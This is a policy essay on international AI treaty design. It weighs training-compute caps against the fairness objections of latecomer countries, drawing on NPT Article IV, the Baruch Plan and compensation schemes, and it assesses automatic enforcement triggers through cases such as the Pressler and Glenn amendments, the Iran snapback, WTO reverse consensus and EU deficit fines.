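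Benefit-sharing works like the payment in the worked example. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to AI models, dedicated computing capacity or cash, and says recipient countries should lead in deciding what would attract them. He also warns that a state might accept chips or model weights and then defect. Remote access would be safer for suppliers because they could withdraw it, but recipients would then depend on the suppliers' goodwill.

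The main penalty would be expulsion, which would cut a violator off from frontier hardware and software. That could hurt Malaysia badly, but it would be awkward to use against the United States, home to the leading developers and chip designers. Allies have some leverage, because Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. To use it, they would have to confront the country that protects them militarily. O'Keefe recognises part of the problem, since he wants procedures to check powerful members' "unilateral impulses" and warns that governments may be lenient towards their national champions.

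Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence between great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They also propose controls to keep chips and model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors.

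| Proposal | Who makes decisions | Limits on leading powers | Measures against outsiders | If a leading power cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, each with a veto | The same training limits as other members | No large AI clusters, and force as a last resort | The other council member could act alone |
| If Anyone Builds It | Fifteen-member council without vetoes | The same training limits as other members | Much the same as in Scher and colleagues' draft | A majority could order an inspection |
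| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies at the core | Common standards enforced by each government | No access to frontier chips and cloud computing | Other members could try to expel it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each government for itself | No agreed training limit | Controls aimed at rogue actors | Rivals could sabotage its project |

Hendrycks and colleagues give the most direct answer to who would act against a great power. A rival could sabotage its data centres without any council's permission. But sabotage works only if the rival detects the project in time, can damage it and will risk retaliation. Very few countries could do all this. The others would depend on a great power that shared their concern. That power would act on its own interests, and might well tolerate the same project in an ally.

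## The right to develop technology and the ladder-kicking charge

MIRI's draft would set one training limit for every country, but developers in the United States, China and a few other places had already passed that limit when MIRI proposed it. Latecomers could fairly call this ladder-kicking, meaning that leaders forbid others the means they used to get ahead. NPT negotiators faced a similar worry in the 1960s and responded by writing a right to peaceful nuclear technology into the treaty.

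### What Article IV promises

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they respect the ban on spreading or acquiring weapons. Members also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help are to pay particular attention to developing countries.

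Futter and Samuel's *Accommodating Nutopia* (2023) traces Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, to proposals by Nigeria, Italy and Mexico in 1966. Futter and Samuel suggest that the superpowers accepted the article because they wanted a non-proliferation rule in place before other countries followed China, which had tested a bomb in 1964. The same right appears in the preamble of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, and Futter and Samuel argue that many governments in the Global South would not have signed without it. Most of those governments had shown no interest in a bomb, so their insistence on the right is hard to dismiss as cover for a weapons programme.

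The main dispute is about uranium enrichment, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Article IV does not mention enrichment. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reports that American officials told other negotiators, and later the US Senate, that the treaty allowed enrichment under safeguards. But several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out a right to fuel technology or obliged suppliers to provide fuel, and the negotiators did not adopt them.

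Iran claims much more. In April 2026 its Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna asserted an inalienable right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle". At the other extreme, the non-proliferation specialists Sokolski and Squassoni deny that there is any right to make fuel. They point out that Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries wanted the treaty to rule out fuel-making, and that other negotiators assured them the subject would come up later, but it never did.

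Goodman's reading fits this history best. The failed amendments show that negotiators refused to promise anyone enrichment technology, but they do not show that negotiators banned it. A member may therefore enrich uranium under safeguards if it can, and other members may refuse to sell it the equipment.

American governments have interpreted the treaty in different ways, though its wording has not changed. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, senior officials under George W. Bush and Obama publicly conceded that Iran had a right to make nuclear fuel. Energy Central, an energy-industry website, reported that the American representative at the 2026 review conference called such rights "imaginary".

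Suppliers have narrowed the right in practice. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology more tightly than the NPT requires, and the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to give up both in exchange for a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Goodman, a former State Department official, sees little evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights, and notes that nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30. That is good evidence against the claim that suppliers keep poor countries from using nuclear energy, but it doesn't address the complaint of a country that wants to make its own fuel, which suppliers are trying to discourage.

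### Iran compared with other countries that enrich

Iran complains that other non-nuclear-weapon states enrich uranium without penalty. South Korea belongs in the comparison too, because its scientists once enriched uranium without telling the IAEA.

| Country | Enrichment | Additional Protocol | Undeclared enrichment as an NPT member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Commercial plant at Almelo | In force | None found |
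| Japan | Commercial plant at Rokkasho | In force | None found |
| Brazil | Small plant at Resende and a naval programme | Refused | None found |
| South Korea | No plant | In force | Laboratory experiments in 2000 |
| Iran | Plants at Natanz and Fordow, bombed in 2025 | Signed but not in force | Secret programme that inspectors confirmed in 2003 |

Iran's record differs in a relevant way from those of the Netherlands and Japan. Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors for about 18 years, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Brazil also once had a secret military programme, but ended it before joining the NPT. It has since continued to enrich uranium without facing sanctions, despite refusing the Additional Protocol.

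South Korea is the more awkward case for the IAEA. Its scientists enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%, far above what a power reactor needs. The board expressed serious concern in 2004 but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. The tiny quantity and South Korea's cooperation justified a milder penalty than Iran's, but they are weaker reasons for not making a formal finding, since both countries had failed to declare enrichment. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process that would lead to civil enrichment in South Korea.

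Uranium enrichment can be dangerous even in a country with a good record. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb.

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium up to 3.67%, but positions have hardened since Trump withdrew from it despite Iran's compliance. In October 2026 Iran's envoy accused the IAEA and the Security Council of "blatant hypocrisy", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The following month the foreign ministry said Iran would not suspend or reduce enrichment to reach an agreement with Washington, according to Russia's state-owned Sputnik. Iran has a weak claim to be treated exactly like Japan, but it has reason to ask what it would now have to do for the United States to accept any Iranian enrichment.

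### What a right to AI could cover

An AI treaty that copied Article IV would have to settle what the right includes. Using a foreign model resembles running a reactor on imported fuel, while training one's own resembles enriching uranium. Access to chips falls between the two, because the same chips can run a foreign model or train a domestic one.

| What the right covers | What a country gains | Who could take it away |
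|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on a foreign company's servers | AI services without owning chips | The company or its government, at once |
| Downloading a model's weights | Private use and local adaptation | Nobody, once the files are copied |
| Buying chips | The means to run models and train small ones | Suppliers, by stopping deliveries and repairs |
| Training models up to the treaty's limit | Control over data, language and design | Whoever approves training runs |

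Even with a right to train AI models, few countries could do so on their own today. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with the chips AI needs, and that the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, therefore sees open-weight models, which anyone can download, as one of the main ways for the Global South to gain AI capacity.

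He does not think cheap access to models is enough. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, but a country that rents such a model still sends its data abroad and hasn't learned to train or align one for its own institutions. Even a downloaded model reflects someone else's choices about languages and data.

Downloadable model weights are the hardest form of access to withdraw and to make safe. Gomes reports an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The model was closed but had a paid customisation service, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent this. But a company can shut down a customisation service, whereas it can't recall downloaded weights. Leading states might therefore prefer to promise only hosted access, which is the least useful kind for a government that wants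 independence.

### The original ladder

The German economist Friedrich List, with Britain in mind, wrote in 1841 that a country which had reached the top through protection would naturally kick away the ladder and preach free trade to everyone else. The economist Ha-Joon Chang revived the argument in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), which compares the policies rich countries now recommend with those they used while developing.

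Britain protected its manufacturers for more than a century before it turned to free trade in the mid-nineteenth century. Between the Civil War and the Second World War, the United States mostly kept tariffs on manufactured imports at around 40% or more. The Netherlands had no patent law from 1869 to 1912. Today's trade rules limit tariffs and subsidies and require members to protect patents. Chang argues that through these rules, rich countries are denying poor ones the tools that they themselves used.

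In a review of the book, the trade historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang had looked only at countries that succeeded, without checking whether countries that failed had used the same policies even more heavily. The United States also had abundant land, mass immigration and a huge internal market, and might have grown as fast or faster with lower tariffs.

Irwin's objection weakens the claim that current rules keep poor countries poor. If tariffs did little for American growth, latecomers lose little from a ban on them. But the complaint about fairness still partly holds, because rich countries kept the freedom to try these policies and now want others to give it up.

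There is less doubt that computing power advanced AI than that tariffs made rich countries rich. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed agreement would cap the computing power used in training, write that recent advances have come first and foremost from increasing it. Chang's complaint about trade rules and the complaint about a training cap both concern a rule that applies to every country but takes effect after some have already benefited from its absence. But a tariff mainly hurts trading partners and the country's own consumers, whereas a sufficiently dangerous AI system could hurt people everywhere. That is a better reason to stop latecomers than rich countries have had for restricting tariffs.

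### The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his plan for an international nuclear authority to the United Nations. Under the plan, the Security Council veto would not protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States was still armed. Even after disarmament, only the Americans and their wartime partners would have known from experience how to build a bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not count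 on the goodwill of the majority that would run the authority.

The Soviet Union was secretly working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so it had a motive to reject almost any plan with real inspections. Hatz reports that other scholars also blame Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics for the failure. But Gromyko's point about the sequence was reasonable whatever his motives. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude from the episode that rivals won't see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

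The MIRI draft is better than the Baruch Plan in this respect, because its training ban would bind the United States and China from the start. However, the leading AI developers would keep both their knowledge and their existing models, whereas the Baruch Plan would eventually have left the United States with knowledge but no bombs.

### Who makes the charge about AI

No country has to obey an international training cap yet, so most complaints concern chip controls or proposals to restrict open models. Chinese officials make the charge most directly. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, vice-minister Wu Zhaohui said that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. The month before, China had published a governance proposal opposing exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. China is poorly placed to speak for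 latecomers, however, because it has the second-largest AI industry and would share control of the MIRI agreement with the United States.

Scholars from developing countries tend to frame the charge as one of dependence. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a "contemporary form of technological colonialism", in which poorer countries rely on systems designed for conditions elsewhere and have little say in the rules. Gomes argues that restricting open models would deepen this dependence and push users towards unsupervised suppliers. None of the three rejects regulation. Okolo and Raji want developing countries to have a larger role in writing it, and Gomes proposes safeguards built into chips.

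A related charge is that large companies promote fear of AI to exclude competitors. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some big technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were spreading the idea that AI could cause human extinction to bring about regulation. The same year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture". US Vice-President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that governments should ask whether a safety rule requested by a "massive incumbent" would benefit the public or the incumbent.

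Charges of ladder-kicking need different evidence when they are made against companies than when they are made against countries. An expensive licence could shut out a start-up in California as easily as one in Lagos, and a government could fix that by exempting small developers. The exemption would not help a Nigerian laboratory that could not buy chips. Vance wanted both lighter rules for newcomers and continued American leadership in AI, so a person can consistently make the charge against companies while being a target of the charge against countries.

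A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop the largest companies from doing what they spend most of their money on, so it is unlikely to be a scheme to enrich them. They would keep valuable models that no newcomer could legally match by the same means, but they would lose the growth their investors expect.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the latecomer

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using it, and anyone could train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, about 2.5% of the original amount. A laboratory in Kenya training a model from scratch could use only 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what R1 took, so it could not build an equivalent with the same methods.

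The limit is low enough to affect countries well behind the leaders. A thousand H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach it in about a month. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost roughly $31 million, which many middle-income governments could afford.

Better methods could let a latecomer catch up without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match R1 with a quarter of the computing after about 15 months, or by spring 2026. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the requirement would take more than four years to fall to 10^24.

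However, the draft would ban much of the research behind this progress. The technical body would also monitor medium-sized training runs, partly to see how methods were improving, and could lower the limits in response. If a country found a cheaper way to match the leaders' abilities, the body might therefore have a reason to block it.

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for letting old models continue. Many have open weights, and nobody can stop people from using files already on computers around the world. For R1, this largely answers the ladder-kicking charge. Its roughly 670 billion weights take up about 670 gigabytes, so holding them takes at least nine H100s. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a member country could run R1 on such a cluster without asking anybody.

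The argument does not apply to closed models, because they exist only on their owners' servers and a treaty could require the owners to shut them down. If an American company kept a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a Kenyan laboratory could not download it or train an equally capable one. The draft could reduce this advantage by requiring owners to withdraw closed models above the limit, or to sell access to users in all member countries on the same terms. Publishing the models' weights would be more equal still, but would also make the models available to criminals.

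Another reply is that the leaders would give up the most progress. A company able to train with 10^27 FLOP would be limited to 10^24, while a country that had never passed 10^23 would lose nothing at first. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cede America's technological lead. As old models aged, a latecomer working at the limit could produce new ones as good as anybody else's. This is a substantial sacrifice, but the leaders would be giving up future gains while keeping advantages that others could no longer acquire in the same way.

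Poor countries also have reason to fear uncontrolled AI. If Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban protects people in Malawi as much as people in California. Poor countries would also be less able than rich ones to cope with lesser harms, such as an engineered disease. This is a strong argument for a limit, even if the countries proposing it are hypocrites, but it doesn't determine who should bear the burden. If R1 is safe enough for DeepSeek to keep, a faithful copy trained by Kenya should be too.

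Scher and colleagues could answer that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. That justifies stopping an experiment with new methods at R1's scale, but it is a less convincing reason to stop an inspected run that repeats a known method. The draft's technical body could permit such a run as an exception, although the United States or China could veto it.

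### Whether compensation meets the objection

Leaders could try to compensate latecomers for accepting a limit. Before the 2026 New Delhi summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a shared public infrastructure that would give developing countries computing credits, multilingual models and training for officials and developers. It also suggested pooling patents and charging poorer countries less for licences, as drug companies have done for some medicines. These proposals were meant to spread AI fairly, but leaders could offer the same things in exchange for accepting a limit.

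The NPT shows that such promises can be worth something. According to Goodman, the IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than inflation, population growth and increased membership would explain. Donors earmarked some of the extra money for projects in NPT member states.

When negotiators wrote the NPT, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. In Article V, whose text UNODA publishes, members also promised non-nuclear states the benefits of such explosions at the lowest possible price, with no charge for research and development. The idea proved impractical, and no non-nuclear state ever received those benefits. A treaty that promised access to named AI models could likewise leave its members with a right to obsolete models.

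Suppliers can also break off a useful arrangement. When Bush offered reliable reactor fuel in 2004 to countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, some governments suspected an attempt to take away their right to the technology. Analysts considered the open market for fuel healthy, according to the International Peace Institute (2010), but a few companies and countries dominated it. Iran had a particular reason for doubt because under the shah it had invested in an enrichment plant based in France, and after the 1979 revolution it never received the fuel it had expected.

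AI companies can cut off customers even faster. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China and other places where it did not offer its services. A year later Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. India had not adopted those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A hospital system or tax office that depended on a foreign model would be much more vulnerable to a cutoff than a company that lost its email.

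The IAEA reduced the risk of countries losing their nuclear fuel supply by setting up a reserve in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019. The reserve can supply an eligible country whose normal deliveries stop for political reasons, and it holds enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A country doesn't have to give up enrichment to qualify. An international body could similarly keep data centres in several regions and guarantee computing time to treaty members. It would need to own the chips and hold copies of the models. Otherwise, suppliers could still cut off the service.

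Some kinds of compensation are easier to take back than others. Money, training and open weights are hard to take back once delivered, although an open model loses value as better ones appear. Chips already in a country are fairly secure, but under the MIRI draft a member would have to surrender its larger clusters if it left the agreement. Hosted access is the easiest benefit to offer, but the provider can also withdraw it more easily than any of the others.

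Benefit-sharing could therefore satisfy a government that mainly wants better health care or higher productivity, if it gets enough of the benefit upfront or from a body that no single supplier controls. It would do less for a government that wants to build the technology itself. Brazil developed its own centrifuges even though it could buy reactor fuel abroad, and it would probably see a guaranteed subscription to an American or Chinese model as a poor substitute for training its own.

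## Automatic triggers and political discretion

A country that is behind in AI and is asked to accept a limit would want some assurance that the leading countries will also be penalized if they break it. One common suggestion is an automatic trigger, under which a defined event leads to a penalty unless someone blocks it. The hope is that officials will be unable to spare their allies if they can't choose whom to punish. But a trigger usually covers only some of the decisions involved in enforcement.

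### Five steps from violation to penalty

Someone has to detect a possible violation, such as an unexplained rise in a data centre's electricity use. An official or panel then determines that a forbidden training run took place. A political body decides whether to respond, and governments carry out the penalty, perhaps by stopping chip deliveries. Someone may later waive or end the penalty.

An automatic trigger typically ties the penalty to the finding of a violation, so nobody has to decide separately whether to impose it. An enforcer who wants to protect an ally can still avoid investigating, decline to find a violation, carry out the penalty half-heartedly, or waive it.

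Voting rules matter most at the decision step. Suppose a council of 15 states can punish a violator only if all of them agree, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to protect it. If they make up their minds independently, the chance of a penalty is:

0.9^15 ≈ 21%

The council could reverse the rule, so that the penalty applies unless all 15 agree to cancel it. One protector then can't save the violator, but one accuser can punish an innocent state. If each member has a 10% chance of insisting on an unfounded penalty, out of rivalry or by mistake, the chance that the penalty stands is:

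1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 79%

Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. A reversed rule is much safer when an independent panel must first confirm the violation, or when a large majority, rather than everyone, can cancel the penalty.

### American nuclear sanctions

The Pressler amendment reversed the default, so aid to Pakistan would stop unless the president issued a certificate each year. But the government responsible for the certification also wanted the aid to continue. Reagan's (1986) *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* gave the required certification in a single sentence and cited no evidence.

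The certification requirement even gave US officials a reason not to learn the facts. According to the Wilson Center, they feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its nuclear work, certification would become impossible. Because of the trigger, the political argument shifted from whether to punish Pakistan to what the US government could admit it knew.

Severe penalties can also make exemptions more likely. According to the National Security Archive, during the 1987 dispute over Pakistani smuggling, Congressman James Leach complained that the Solarz amendment, which cut off aid over illegal purchases, put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". Congress had more success with a time limit. It let Pakistan's waiver from the Symington amendment lapse that autumn, which temporarily halted new aid commitments, and then renewed it for two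 and a half years instead of the six Reagan had wanted.

The Glenn amendment, first adopted in 1977, was the most automatic of these laws. Grimmett (2001), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, explains that once the president determined that a non-nuclear-weapon state had exploded a nuclear device, he had to impose sanctions "forthwith". By 1998 he could delay them for up to 30 days of a congressional session but could not waive them on his own authority, and the law had no procedure for ending them. It used the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which includes France and China, so their tests in 1995 and 1996 could not trigger it.

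India announced three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions two days later. He did the same to Pakistan on 30 May, two days after its first tests, and did not use the permitted delay in either case. The response was quick and even-handed, but both governments had announced their tests, so Washington could not dispute the facts. The facts were less clear in September 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that it probably was not one, but some government scientists disagreed, and many outsiders still suspect an Israeli test. A finding against Israel would have put its American aid at risk under the Glenn amendment.

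The sanctions on India and Pakistan soon began to loosen, and American farmers benefited first. On 14 July 1998 Congress exempted farm credits, in time for American growers to bid the next day on supplying Pakistan with 365,000 tonnes of wheat. The administration also decided to abstain on an IMF loan to Pakistan instead of opposing it. In October Congress let Clinton waive many of the sanctions for a year, and in 1999 it gave him authority to waive them all indefinitely. His waiver that October was broader for India than for Pakistan, where the army had just seized power.

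President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), Pakistan had an external debt of $32 billion and badly needed the relief. Strategic usefulness had again decided the outcome, this time in the decision to waive sanctions. Grimmett cites a US trade commission report that the original penalties had little overall effect on India but appeared to hurt Pakistan more.

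### The snapback on Iran

When negotiators agreed to lift UN sanctions on Iran in 2015, they expected that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore them. Security Council Resolution 2231 (text in United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015) therefore included a "snapback" procedure. Any state taking part in the nuclear deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to prevent their return. The state that gave notice could stop the process by telling the Council that the problem had been resolved.

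The trigger could only restore UN sanctions on Iran. When the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, Iran could have complained to the Security Council, but there was no automatic penalty for the United States. Iran's practical remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments.

The resolution also left room for argument about who could trigger the snapback. The United States tried to do so in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it claimed a "fixed right" to use the snapback because the resolution named it as a participant. Most Council members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

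Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback themselves on 28 August 2025, with strong evidence of a violation. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites IAEA findings that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limit and built a stockpile nearly 50 times the permitted size. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the snapback until April 2026, whose text appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

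Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European states had broken their own commitments and had not properly completed the deal's dispute procedure, and that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October. The Europeans replied that they had followed the resolution "to the letter". They have the better case on the text, because paragraph 11 does not require the accusing state to have met its own commitments, and paragraph 10 only encourages states to use the dispute procedure. The argument about expiry depends on the other two, since paragraph 9 prevents the resolution from ending if sanctions have already returned. But a fairer trigger might well have required the accusing state to show that it had met its own commitments.

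The snapback formally restored the sanctions but not the means of enforcing them. The Council's sanctions committee works by consensus, and Russia and China opposed its draft report, an update to the sanctions list and the appointment of eight experts to monitor compliance (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft, supported by 11 members, that would have extended the expert panel's mandate (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026). The dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees by at least eight months, the longest such delay in the Council's history.

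In a VOA editorial, the US government accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored sanctions. Without an expert panel, the Council had no independent investigators to check the charge.

### The World Trade Organization

Under the trade rules in force before 1995, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this with reverse consensus, under which members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, which members can refuse only by consensus. One government can therefore trigger enforcement, but this is safer than acting on an accusation alone because a panel of experts has to find a violation first.

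The system could bind even the United States. After the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs in November 2003, the European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, also won a case against the United States, over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators set its permitted retaliation at $21 million a year. Antigua had the same right to retaliate as the European Union but far less ability to do so, because cutting off American imports would have hurt Antigua more than the United States. It later received permission to suspend protection for American copyrights and patents, but this did not produce a settlement.

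Members still had to choose the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, so any member could block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their authority and missed deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By December 2019 only one of the seven seats was filled, and an appeal needs three judges. A losing government can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, so the ruling does not take effect. Indonesia did this in December 2022, and the United States did it the following month, over another set of steel tariffs. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join.

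### European deficit rules

European Union (EU) rules require governments to keep their deficits below 3% of national income. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed moving France and Germany a step closer to sanctions. The proposal needed two-thirds of the finance ministers' weighted votes, and France and Germany could each vote in the other's case. It failed, and the ministers suspended the procedure. The EU's top court ruled in 2004 that they had no power to suspend it in that way, but it could not make them vote for the next step. In February 2005 the ministers took that step against Greece. Greece had a larger deficit and had misreported its accounts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the larger countries had clearly benefited from being able to vote in each other's cases.

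In 2011 the EU reversed its voting rule on fines, so that a fine the Commission recommends for a euro country now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The first serious test came in July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission had to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of national income, but it could also recommend reducing or cancelling it. It recommended cancelling both fines, citing the countries' reforms and difficult economic conditions. The new voting rule then protected this leniency, because ministers would have needed a qualified majority to reject the recommendation.

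Portugal is not a powerful country, so favouritism towards the strong does not fully explain why it escaped a fine. A fine would also have increased the deficits it was meant to reduce. But when the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, was asked earlier that year why the Commission gave France leeway on its deficit, he replied "because it is France". The 2011 reform had reduced the ministers' power to protect one another by giving more discretion to the Commission, whose own president admitted that it treated countries differently.

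The EU has found it easier to punish false reporting. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for misreported regional accounts. Those cases depended on what officials had recorded, so the EU could impose the fines without judging how much austerity a country could bear.

### Less favouritism, or favouritism elsewhere

| Rule | What it made automatic | Where discretion survived |
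|---|---|---|
| Pressler amendment | Loss of aid without a yearly certificate | The president's finding |
| Glenn amendment | Sanctions once the president found a test | The finding, and later waivers |
| Iran snapback | Return of sanctions 30 days after a complaint | The choice to accuse, and enforcement afterwards |
| WTO reverse consensus | Adoption of rulings and permission to retaliate | Appointment of judges, and use of the permission |
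| EU fines since 2011 | Approval of the Commission's recommendation | The recommendation itself |

These rules mostly moved favouritism to another step. They reduced it where the facts were public or an independent panel established them, as with the 1998 nuclear tests and the American steel tariffs. But neither India nor Pakistan was a close American ally in 1998, so the Glenn amendment has never been applied in the hardest case, a nuclear test by a close ally.

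Moving discretion to another stage can still be an improvement if it makes the discretion easier to see. A president has to sign a document to waive a sanction, which leaves a clearer record than quietly deciding not to punish an ally. Under the 1999 law, Clinton and Bush could lift the military and export sanctions only by certifying to Congress that a particular restriction was not in the national security interest. The Pressler amendment was less transparent because the real decision was made in secret assessments of what Pakistan possessed.

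### A trigger for AI

An AI treaty could set a trigger on training compute or on unregistered chips, but either kind of violation is harder to establish than a nuclear test. Suppose investigators know that a developer ran 1,000 chips for 30 days, but can only estimate that each sustained between 2 × 10^14 and 6 × 10^14 operations a second. The total would be between about 5 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the developer might have used only half of its allowance or exceeded it by more than 50%, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide whether the developer was punished.

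Unregistered chips are easier to count, because a chip is either in the register or not. But a chip might be missing because of late paperwork, a resale or a repair, so a sensible trigger would ignore small numbers and give owners a short period to correct mistakes. This trigger would miss a forbidden training run on registered chips, so a treaty would probably also need a separate trigger for such runs.

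False alarms could outnumber real violations even if monitoring were fairly accurate. Suppose ten of 2,000 data centres are breaking the rules, and the monitoring system catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would produce nine correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so roughly two-thirds of automatic penalties would fall on innocent operators. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98% of the cases flagged by both would be real. But a government allowed to refuse the second check could protect itself by doing so, so refusal should have its own consequence.

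With a fixed threshold, developers also know exactly how far they can go. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay within the limits. DeepSeek used about 2,000 of these chips to train the model on which it built R1, and the US government took a year to tighten the rule. Under a training limit, a developer might similarly split one large run into several smaller ones, or train a model to just below the limit and continue under another name. To prevent this, the treaty could count linked runs together, but officials would have to judge which runs were linked, and that would give them another opportunity to favour a friend.

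The clearest benefit of a trigger is predictability. A developer that knows the consequences in advance can avoid them, and a weaker state doesn't need a great power's permission to start a case. But predictable penalties can cause escalation that neither side wants. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat a snapback of UN sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Soon after the sanctions returned in 2025, its foreign minister said that a recent agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections was no longer relevant. The American and Israeli bombing that June had already damaged cooperation, so the snapback was not the only cause. Still, an AI trigger that led China or the United States to expel inspectors could leave other states knowing less about the most dangerous training runs.

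The automatic response should be mild and easy to reverse. A confirmed alarm could require the developer to pause the training run, preserve its records and admit inspectors, and require suppliers to suspend new chip deliveries for 30 days. This would cost an innocent developer some time, but it would prevent a guilty one from finishing the run while governments argued. Longer sanctions would require a finding by an independent panel and would then stand unless a large majority cancelled them. Military force should never be automatic, because a false alarm could start a war.

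Even this design would affect states unequally. A pause in chip deliveries could stop a Malaysian project, but stopping an American one would require Taiwan to withhold chips from the country that helps to defend it. A great power could also obstruct the bodies that enforce the treaty instead of opposing the penalty itself, as the United States did at the WTO and Russia and China did over Iran. The treaty could make this harder by funding its investigators in advance and keeping panel members in office until their successors take over. It would also need to appoint the panel before the first serious accusation, when governments do not yet know whom it will judge.

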